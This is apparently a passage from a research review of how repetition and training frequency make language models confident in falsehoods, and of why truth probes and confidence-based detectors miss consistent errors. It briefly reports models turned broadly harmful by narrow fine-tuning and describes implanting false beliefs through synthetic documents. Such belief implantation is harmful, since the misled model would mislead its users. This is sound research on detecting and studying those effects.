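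These results suggest a difference between myths and ordinary mistakes. People who get an obscure date wrong give many different dates, whereas people who repeat a myth mostly give the same wrong answer. If the results from mathematics apply here, training slightly favors the truth when errors are scattered but not when they are shared.

Krestnikov also changed the proportions of correct and incorrect solutions in the training text. When a consistent false rule supplied half of the text, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 53% of pairs. This rose to 72% when the rule supplied 60% of the text and to 90% when it supplied 80%. Each problem had only one false answer, so splitting probability among false answers can't affect this comparison. Correct answers did better against random errors. When four different errors accompanied each correct solution, matching the training frequencies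 would have given correct answers a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter model gave them 36%.

### The illusory truth effect in people and in prompts

People are also more inclined to believe what they have heard before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In the first experiment, in 1977, students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated repeated statements as more likely to be true, whether or not they were. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts the effect at half a standard deviation, and notes that it occurs even when a statement contradicts what the person already knows. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

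*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Both groups gave higher truth ratings to statements they had previously rated for something else, such as interest. Earlier exposure did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance. It also had no effect on truth ratings when participants had first judged the statement's truth.

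In GPT-3's case, the earlier exposure was text in the same prompt. Unlike repetition in training, repeating a sentence in a prompt doesn't change the network's weights, so its influence disappears when the prompt does. Griffin and colleagues considered fine-tuning the model on the statements instead, but decided that this would be more like testing people on facts they had learned at school.

Newer models differ in how they respond to repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four models by showing them five simulated social media feeds, each containing the same statement, and then having them rate it alongside new ones. Repetition raised only the truth ratings of Gemma 3 4B. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment, which suggests a general response to familiar text. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements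 as slightly truer but lower in other respects, and repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

Both studies measured stated ratings, so they don't show what happened to the models' internal confidence. In both the human effect and the training experiments, repetition makes a claim more credible or more probable, but the causes may have little in common. People process a repeated sentence more easily, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to predict it.

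### How far do the effects extend to larger models and real text?

Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals covered eight models. The largest, Kimi Linear, has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons, so the effect isn't confined to very small networks.

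The effect did not carry over fully to other uses of the same fact. Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four listed cities, and used a fixed rule to turn seven such answers into a choice between eight cities. Models trained on false statements chose the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than models trained on true ones. A falsehood can therefore have a high teacher-forced probability in wordings close to the training text but much less influence elsewhere. A test of confidence that uses only such wordings will overstate how thoroughly the model has learned the claim.

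The same study also tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text in which 100 passages based on the posts made up less than 2% of the tokens. When they asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires, 15 of its 36 answers said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. These counts don't measure how confident the model was.

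The matched controls, Krestnikov's changes of proportion, and Tong and colleagues' doses of claims about invented people together make a good case that a claim's relative frequency affects the probability a model gives it. The numbers probably don't transfer to ordinary training. In most of these experiments, the researchers added a concentrated dose of claims at the end of training, while a popular myth is spread thinly through trillions of tokens. Several of them also added the false text after instruction training, whereas developers of assistants do instruction training after pretraining, which gives it a chance to correct what the model picked up from the web. Krestnikov did train models from the beginning, but on mostly artificial mathematics. No one in these studies varied the frequency of a familiar myth throughout a large model's pretraining and then measured the finished assistant's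 confidence in it.

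## Do hidden states separate true statements from familiar ones?

A model may assign high probability to a popular myth even though its hidden states contain a signal that the myth is false. A probe that could detect this signal would catch mistakes that token probabilities and repeated samples miss. Researchers disagree about how much information about truth hidden states contain. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, conclude that large models represent the truth or falsehood of simple statements in a form that a linear probe can detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether it is true.

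The studies disagree partly because they used different material. Marks and Tegmark wrote the statements themselves and chose facts the models probably knew, whereas Cheang and colleagues studied mistakes the models made on their own. Neither study tested popular falsehoods.

### How to build a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark generated sets of statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They kept the statements simple and uncontroversial to study how LLaMA 2 models (7 to 70 billion parameters) represent facts, not how many facts the models have learned.

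The researchers first had to find out which hidden states to probe. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Apart from the states at the city's name and at the answer itself, the ones that most affected the model's output were at the statement's last word and full stop. Information about the whole statement seems to collect there, so the probes read the hidden state at the full stop.

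The simplest probe needs only two averages. If $\mu^+$ is the average hidden state for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones, then

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state of a new statement after subtracting the overall average. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then $\theta$ is (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second number. A new statement at (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 3) after subtracting the overall average of (2, 1), and its score is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

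Models also appear to use this direction. Marks and Tegmark derived $\theta$ from statements about cities and their negations, then added it to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.85. Subtracting $\theta$ from the hidden states of true statements had an effect of 0.97 in the opposite direction.

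### Truth or probable text?

Language models usually give true statements a higher probability than false ones, so a probe could score well by detecting probability instead of truth. In LLaMA 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish vocabulary.

Adding the word "not" reverses the relationship between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about vocabulary, so a probe that read only probability would get most of these wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* recommends the negated sets for telling truth apart from probability, and reports that truth probes for LLaMA 2 70B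 often work on them too.

Marks and Tegmark also trained a control probe on text that was neither true nor false. Each passage ended with either the most probable next token according to the older LLaMA 13B or the 100th most probable, so the probe could learn only from probability. It did well on Spanish vocabulary, where probability and truth nearly coincide, and worse than chance on datasets where they conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

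The training statements have to rule out other shortcuts as well. A probe trained only on sentences like "Beijing is in China" might learn that the two names are closely associated, which they also are in "Beijing is not in China". Training on both forms removes this shortcut, and it improved accuracy on other negated statements. Model size also matters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same one. A probe on a smaller model may therefore detect something more superficial than truth.

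The signals for truth and probability may still overlap. Adding the control probe's direction to false vocabulary statements had an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, not far below the 0.85 for the truth direction, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on the same control text in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes transferred better to true and false statements when they read a summary of how a layer transforms its input instead of the usual activations. A probe that has learned nothing about truth can therefore resemble a truth probe more or less closely, depending on which part of the network it reads.

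On balance, truth probes in large models read more than the probability of the text. But negation doesn't separate truth from common belief:

| Statement | True? | Probable as text? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes, compared with other countries | No |
| People use only ten percent of their brains. | No | Yes | Yes |

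A probe that detects whether people generally accept a statement would classify both statements about Paris correctly. Only the statement about the brain would show that the probe isn't detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed" using their uncontroversial statements.

### How a network could learn truth from agreement

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows how predicting text could produce a truth signal in a network that has no access to facts. It assumes that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that detects a false first claim on a page can therefore better predict the next claim.

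The evidence for this assumption comes from news articles with labelled events. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, a false event in this labelling scheme is one the article describes as not having happened, so the clustering may come from articles that contain many denials rather than from unreliable ones.

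The toy training data make the assumption exact. Each example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When the network reaches "Churchill", it should be sure of "British" if the first pair was right, and should treat all attributes as equally likely if it was wrong. With a very large number of possible attributes, telling the two cases apart lowers the loss on the last token by

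$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

This is 0.69 nats when half of the examples are true, and still 0.06 nats when 99% are.

A network with a single layer can do it by cancellation. Let $g(x)$ be the attribute it has memorised for subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject it has memorised for attribute $y$. After reading $x$ and $y$, its hidden state contains the sum

$$\left(a\,e_{g^{-1}(y)} - b\,e_x\right) + \left(c\,u_{g(x)} - d\,u_y\right),$$

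where the $e$ vectors stand for tokens the network reads, the $u$ vectors for tokens it might predict, and the coefficients $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive. For "France, Paris", the memorised subject for Paris is France and the memorised attribute for France is Paris, so the terms cancel in pairs. If every coefficient is 1 and the vectors are perpendicular with length 1, nothing remains. For "France, Rome" nothing cancels, and the sum has a squared length of 4.

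The network then rescales its hidden state to a fixed length. After a match, the state contains little besides the prediction for the next attribute, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and the network becomes more confident. After a mismatch, the leftover terms take up much of the length, so the prediction shrinks. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate matches from mismatches. When the researchers trained a similar network on data that were 99% true, it memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches, but a probe could not separate true from false until about 7,500.

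The network detects disagreement with what it memorised in training. The paper defines "truth" here as the attribute that is frequent in training for a given subject. If the training text usually paired a subject with a false attribute, the network would presumably memorise the falsehood and treat the truth as a mismatch. The toy data avoid this problem because the wrong attributes are random, so no single falsehood becomes frequent. A myth is more like the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments, where correct answers had no advantage over the false ones.

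Larger models show some of the behaviour the toy account predicts. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability when the test sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Adding the truth direction to its hidden states tended to raise that probability again. The paper presents its mechanism as only one possibility, and large models may produce this behaviour in another way.

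### Errors that look like recall

Comparing an answer with a model's memory can't expose an error that comes from that memory. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because his name often appears alongside that city. He was born in Honolulu, but the answer would match what the model recalled. The paper's contrasting example of a correct use of the association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself this kind of error, because he taught law there and studied elsewhere.

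Cheang and colleagues looked for such errors by putting 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then ran each question again while blocking attention from its last token to the person's name, so that the model could hardly use the name when answering. They measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They classed an error as driven by a learned association with the person if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. By this criterion, 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors (16%) were association-driven.

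Detectors had far more trouble with these errors than with the rest. The scores below are AUROCs for telling each group of Llama's errors from correct answers:

| Detector | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
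| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The hidden states suggest why. When a model has no useful association, its last hidden state depends mostly on the question's template, so the resulting errors cluster together and a probe can learn to locate them. Errors driven by associations are spread out like correct answers and largely overlap with them.

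They are also more common for well-known people, whose popularity Cheang and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia page views:

| Llama's answers about | Correct | Association-driven errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| The most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Association-driven errors, which are harder to detect, rise from about 1% of errors for the least popular people to 29% for the most popular. Testing a detector mainly on obscure people would therefore overstate how well it works on famous ones. Even in the most popular group, though, the easier errors outnumber the harder ones by more than two to one.

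Training a model to refuse questions runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that it had got wrong and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. When the wrong answers were ordinary errors, the model learned to refuse 82% of new questions that led to such errors. But it refused questions that had led to association-driven errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When it was trained on association-driven errors instead, refusals of new questions of that kind rose only to 33%.

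### Does sorting the errors produce the result?

Association-driven errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the study defines these errors. An error counts as association-driven only if it depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does, so similar attention to the name in both groups is unsurprising.

Cheang and colleagues accept this point about attention, but reply that they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, neither of which they had used for sorting, and that this strongly affected both correct answers and association-driven errors. These tests help, but they aren't fully independent. Information about the name travels to the last token mainly through attention, so an answer that changes when the researchers cut that route will usually also change when they corrupt the hidden states at either end.

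The sorting could also affect the detection scores. Blocking the name can change a sharply peaked distribution more than one that was already flat, so the method probably sorts errors by confidence as well as by mechanism. If confident errors go into one group and unconfident errors into the other, the answer's probability will necessarily detect errors poorly in the first group and well in the second. A fairer test would compare errors with correct answers that depend on the name to the same degree.

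The probe's score of 0.69 is stronger evidence for a truth signal than the paper's conclusion suggests. The answer's probability scored 0.49 on the same errors, so the hidden states contained some information about correctness that this probability did not. The probe may have learned which kinds of question the model often gets wrong, such as those about spouses, or it may have detected a weak truth signal. It was trained on only 2,000 examples, and more might improve it.

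The study also didn't count how often the names appear together in training text, but inferred an association from the effect of blocking the name. The wrong parents and birthdays that the models produced are not widely believed. The results apply to errors that a model recalls with confidence, and popular misconceptions may or may not be among them.

### Falsehoods that people used to believe

Old scientific theories include false statements that many people once accepted. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used such statements to study models playing historical characters. They chose ten real people, including Charles Darwin, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light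 waves", and 120 false statements the character would have rejected, on similar topics. The researchers then scored these statements with a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements.

The average score was +0.41 for true statements the character would have accepted, −1.10 for once-believed falsehoods and −0.97 for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The once-believed falsehoods therefore scored no higher than the others. A second probe, trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart, was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model evidently represents which false claims belong to a past era's outlook, but the truth probe doesn't use that information.

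This is good evidence that the probe doesn't simply give high scores to claims that sound plausible or have a history of support, but weaker evidence that it detects truth. Modern text that mentions the aether mostly says that physicists gave it up, so a probe that tracked present-day consensus would give the same scores. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track coherence or likelihood. A current myth would be a harder test, because much of the text about it still presents it as true.

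The probe's readings also didn't simply follow what the model said. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, and it then played the part convincingly. Scores for once-believed falsehoods rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged, the model stood by these falsehoods 14% of the time and by true statements 65% of the time. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then stood by the falsehoods 62% of the time.

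Other training moved the readings much further. In models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, readings for statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28, even though the fine-tuning data were not about history. A truth probe therefore reflects something about the model's current outlook, which training can shift without supplying any new evidence about the statements being tested.

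### Falsehoods that researchers implanted

A more direct test is to change what a model has read about a fact while the fact stays the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents set in a world where a false claim is true, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each of 24 claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to gravity following an inverse cube law.

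For most kinds of claim, a truth probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions followed what the documents had taught the model. It usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as the one about gravity, which often failed to reverse the probe's classification.

Repetition wasn't the only cause. The documents described supporting evidence and consequences in many formats, and Slocum and colleagues found that this variety strongly affected how widely a model applied the claim. As in the other training experiments, the claim was also far more concentrated in the training text than it would be in normal pretraining. Still, the experiment shows that enough consistent false text can make a standard truth probe wrong.

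Slocum and colleagues next looked for any linear signal that still distinguished the falsehoods from true claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and trained each probe on all topics but one. These probes, which were trained with labelled implanted claims, detected most of the falsehoods on the topics left out of their training. They missed the most plausible ones: every false claim about events after the model's pretraining ended, and three of five about earlier events.

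A successful probe of this sort may be detecting something other than disbelief. When the researchers broke one down into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which could have marked their claims as unusual. Popular myths come from ordinary text and might lack this signal.

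A system prompt could also reverse the standard probe's output. Slocum and colleagues wrote prompts that argued for each false claim as convincingly as possible, and the probe then tended to classify the claim as true, although the model often abandoned it under questioning. Prompting a model to play Darwin had no such effect. Probe readings thus depend on a statement's context, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that they also weaken when the statement is reworded.

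### What a probe would have to do with popular falsehoods

To find out what a probe reads, researchers need cases where the possible explanations predict different results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes trained on data where the true answer always goes together with the answer the model was told to give. Testing such a probe on more examples of the same kind can't show which of the two it has learned. Most existing tests likewise can't show whether a probe has learned truth or common belief.

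For tests on popular falsehoods, the probe should be trained only on ordinary facts, so that it can't pick up the style in which people debunk myths. If it tracks truth, it should score each myth below a similarly worded correction, and no higher than a false claim on the same topic that few people believe. Suppose it gives the correction 0.8, the myth 0.6 and the unpopular falsehood 0.1. The myth and its correction are in the right order, but the gap of 0.5 between two equally false claims suggests that the probe is partly responding to familiarity.

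The result would mean most for myths to which the model assigns a higher probability than to their corrections. Researchers should also separate the myths that a model rejects when asked from those it repeats. If the model already gives the correction, a probe that agrees adds little to asking the model. A probe would be useful as a detector if it marked a myth as false while the model asserted it.

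None of these studies did all of this. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, come closest to testing current misconceptions. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 science exam questions, then used the resulting direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA. Choosing by log-probability alone, the five models they tested got 29% to 40% of the questions right. Using this direction raised the scores of the three smallest models, which have 1 to 2 billion parameters, by 5 to 13 percentage points, to roughly 36% to 52%. The smallest gain could be due to chance.

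When Armstrong and colleagues used 50 TruthfulQA questions to find the direction instead, accuracy rose to between 72% and 81%. They conclude that models represent factual correctness and truthfulness separately, because the directions from the two tests were nearly perpendicular in most of the models. A simpler possible explanation is that the direction fitted to TruthfulQA mostly detects the style of the answers. Namjoo and colleagues found that a classifier that never sees the questions can pick out many of TruthfulQA's true answers by their style.

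The modest gain from the science questions is therefore the more relevant result. It suggests that what a small model's hidden states reveal about ordinary facts helps only a little with misconceptions. Larger models might do better, since Marks and Tegmark found a more general representation of truth in LLaMA 2 70B than in its smaller versions. But their probes have not been tested on a current myth together with its correction and an equally false claim that hardly anyone believes.

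## Which errors do confidence-based detectors miss?

Detectors that rely on a model's confidence miss the errors that the model repeats as consistently as its correct answers. These probably include popular falsehoods, but models also repeat mistakes that people rarely make. The number of missed errors depends on the model, the confidence measure and the threshold.

### How a detector turns confidence into a warning

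A detector scores each answer, for example by its semantic entropy or the probability of its tokens, and flags answers that fall on the uncertain side of a threshold. The system can withhold a flagged answer, send it to a person or look for supporting documents. Unflagged answers reach the user without a warning.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, pick the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on answers already marked right or wrong:

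$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(\#\{\text{wrong answers with confidence} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with confidence} < t\}\big).$$

Suppose three wrong answers have confidences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Flagging every answer below a threshold of 0.45 makes only one mistake, missing the error at 0.9. A threshold of 0.92 would catch that error but also flag two correct answers, so the formula selects 0.45. The best overall threshold can therefore miss the most confident error.

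The formula gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms. An operator who can check only a fixed share of answers would instead check the least certain ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* tested shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that token entropy beat methods that used only the text by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. But the models produced fabricated citations with more confidence than real ones, so an operator using token entropy would have checked the fabricated ones last.

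### What semantic entropy was designed to catch

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D).

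Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained common misconceptions, and from systematic failures of reasoning. They write that their method, semantic entropy, "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They nevertheless included errors of every kind when calculating its average AUROC. A probe could in principle have detected the consistent errors too, but it scored lower than semantic entropy, and they took this as a sign that confabulations were a main kind of error. This inference is weak because the probe was a simple classifier trained on only 400 questions per dataset.

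Semantic entropy can also flag correct answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Both are right, but the method treated them as different answers and wrongly flagged them.

### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors catch consistent errors. They recorded the answer a model gave when it always chose the most probable token, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong first answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 others had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

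They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each combination they built one dataset with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones, and kept the numbers of errors and correct answers equal. These are the ranges of AUROC over the eight combinations:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
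|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fell below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations, so a detector that used it would usually have ranked these errors as safer than correct answers. Probes did best, but every error in their training examples was self-consistent, which gave them an advantage. A probe trained on a realistic mixture of errors might do worse.

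### How much of the drop follows from the definition?

Semantic entropy detects these errors so poorly largely because of how the study selected them. If all of a model's samples agree, their entropy is close to zero, and a correct answer can hardly score lower. Suppose that 20% of correct answers vary between samples and the other 80% tie with the errors at zero. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. The result confirms a limit that Farquhar and colleagues had stated, but it doesn't show that other methods must fail too.

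In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) drew three samples per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sorted the errors into repeated ones, where at least two samples agreed, and scattered ones, where no two did. A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for the scattered errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for the repeated ones. They treat this difference as purely descriptive because the comparison is circular, since they used agreement both to sort the errors and to score them.

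Scoring answers in the same groups by how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning shrank the gap to between 0.08 and 0.29. That method still compares samples with each other, so a stricter test used diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, and gave the detector only the steps behind a single answer. With LLaDA, repeated errors were still harder to detect by about 0.1 on all three datasets. Dream showed the same tendency, but the result was statistically clear on only one dataset.

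The probes that Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset lost a similar amount, between 0.06 and 0.14. Their input was hidden states, not the other samples, so the definition can't explain their loss as directly. Repeated errors therefore seem somewhat harder to detect from inside the model, though far from undetectable.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) selected answers by probability instead of agreement. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.535 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the final layer's token distribution did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Even when one token has 95% of the probability, how the rest is distributed contains some information about correctness.

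The sampling temperature also affects which errors count as self-consistent. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1. At temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used, 15 samples would all be wrong about 21% of the time ($0.9^{15}$). At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to $0.81/0.82 \approx 0.988$, and all 15 samples would be wrong about 83% of the time. Some errors that are self-consistent at 0.5 would therefore vary at a higher temperature.

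### Repeated errors in larger and newer models

As models grow, inconsistent errors become much less common, but the number of self-consistent errors stays about the same or rises slightly. Tan and colleagues found this in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The self-consistent errors may not be the same ones at every size, since a larger model may correct some of them but repeat the same wrong answer to questions where a smaller model's wrong answers varied.

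Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, since improving a model wouldn't remove them. Tan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare each answer with the reference, and a manual review of 300 answers differed from the model's judgment on only one. This shows that the comparison was reliable, but not that the references were correct.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 100 TriviaQA questions and checked the apparent errors by hand. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, 4 were correct answers and 1 concerned a disputed question. Of Sonnet's 12, 3 were correct and 1 concerned a disputed question. Some of the correct answers were marked wrong only because the scoring required a particular form of a name. In one case, the reference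 answer wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the model correctly answered eight. A model that has learned the right number will give it in every sample, and a faulty answer key will count it as a self-consistent error.

Some real errors also recurred. DeepSeek repeated its wrong answer in all three further samples for 4 of its 9 remaining errors, and Sonnet did so for 2 of 8. With so few errors, the share for DeepSeek could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement between samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence performed poorly in older models, but this better result also depends on only 17 errors.

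How often a model repeats its errors has little to do with how accurate it is. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on questions about financial documents and sampled eight further answers to each question. Qwen3 8B was right 70% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 60%. But 19% of Qwen's answers were wrong and unanimous, compared with 5% of Llama's. A check for full agreement would therefore miss about 63% of Qwen's errors and about 13% of Llama's. Someone who accepted only unanimous answers would still get a wrong one 23% of the time from Qwen and 14% from Llama.

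### Confident errors about facts that the model knows

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it gives the right one in other circumstances. Simhi and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each question six times after three worked examples. If all six answers were right, they counted the model as knowing the fact; if none was, they counted it as lacking the knowledge. They then classified errors by knowledge and certainty:

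| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model lacks the answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To find errors of the first two kinds, the researchers repeated the known questions with different introductions and one worked example. Between 3% and 14% of the answers were now wrong. For instance, Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

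Of the errors about known facts, 9% to 43% counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The measures were the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy, with thresholds set by the formula above. The errors that counted as certain made up at most a few per cent of the known questions. Whether an error counts as certain also depends on the threshold. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

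Random variation between prompts doesn't fully explain the errors that models make with high certainty. On Google search questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the sets of these errors from two groups of prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors. Most of the high-certainty errors still appeared under only some prompts.

Changing the introduction doesn't change the training text, so a claim's overall frequency can't explain why the answer changed. Frequency could still matter through context, because a model learns which answers follow which kinds of text. But it is hard to see why the training text would connect the Arctic fox with a request for accuracy. So claims common in the training text are not the only source of confident errors.

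A popular falsehood could belong in either row of the table. If the model gives the correction when asked plainly but repeats the myth when the question is introduced differently, the error is certainty misalignment. If the model has learned only the myth, Simhi and colleagues would call the error an uninformed guess, a category that includes memorised misinformation. In their tests, methods that refused uncertain answers worked well overall but much worse on certainty misalignment, while a probe lost little accuracy on those errors.

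### Are the repeated errors popular falsehoods?

Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training could cause self-consistent errors, and they recommend controlled experiments to determine the cause.

Many of the errors probably have little to do with popular belief. One model in the study by Darshan and colleagues gave baseball as Masahito Noto's sport three times, although he plays football. Many people are unlikely to be wrong about his sport. The model may have guessed from his name, as models did with surnames in the experiment on fictional people. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Such a small overlap would be surprising if most of these errors came from myths in web text that both models were trained on.

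Common detection scores fail on questions that do target misconceptions. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from several tests and varied prompt details such as the order of the worked examples or options. Most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same across prompts, whereas many answers changed on Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge. For example, GPT-NeoX 20B changed its choice on 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 52% of the Med-HALT ones, with low accuracy on both (20% and 29%).

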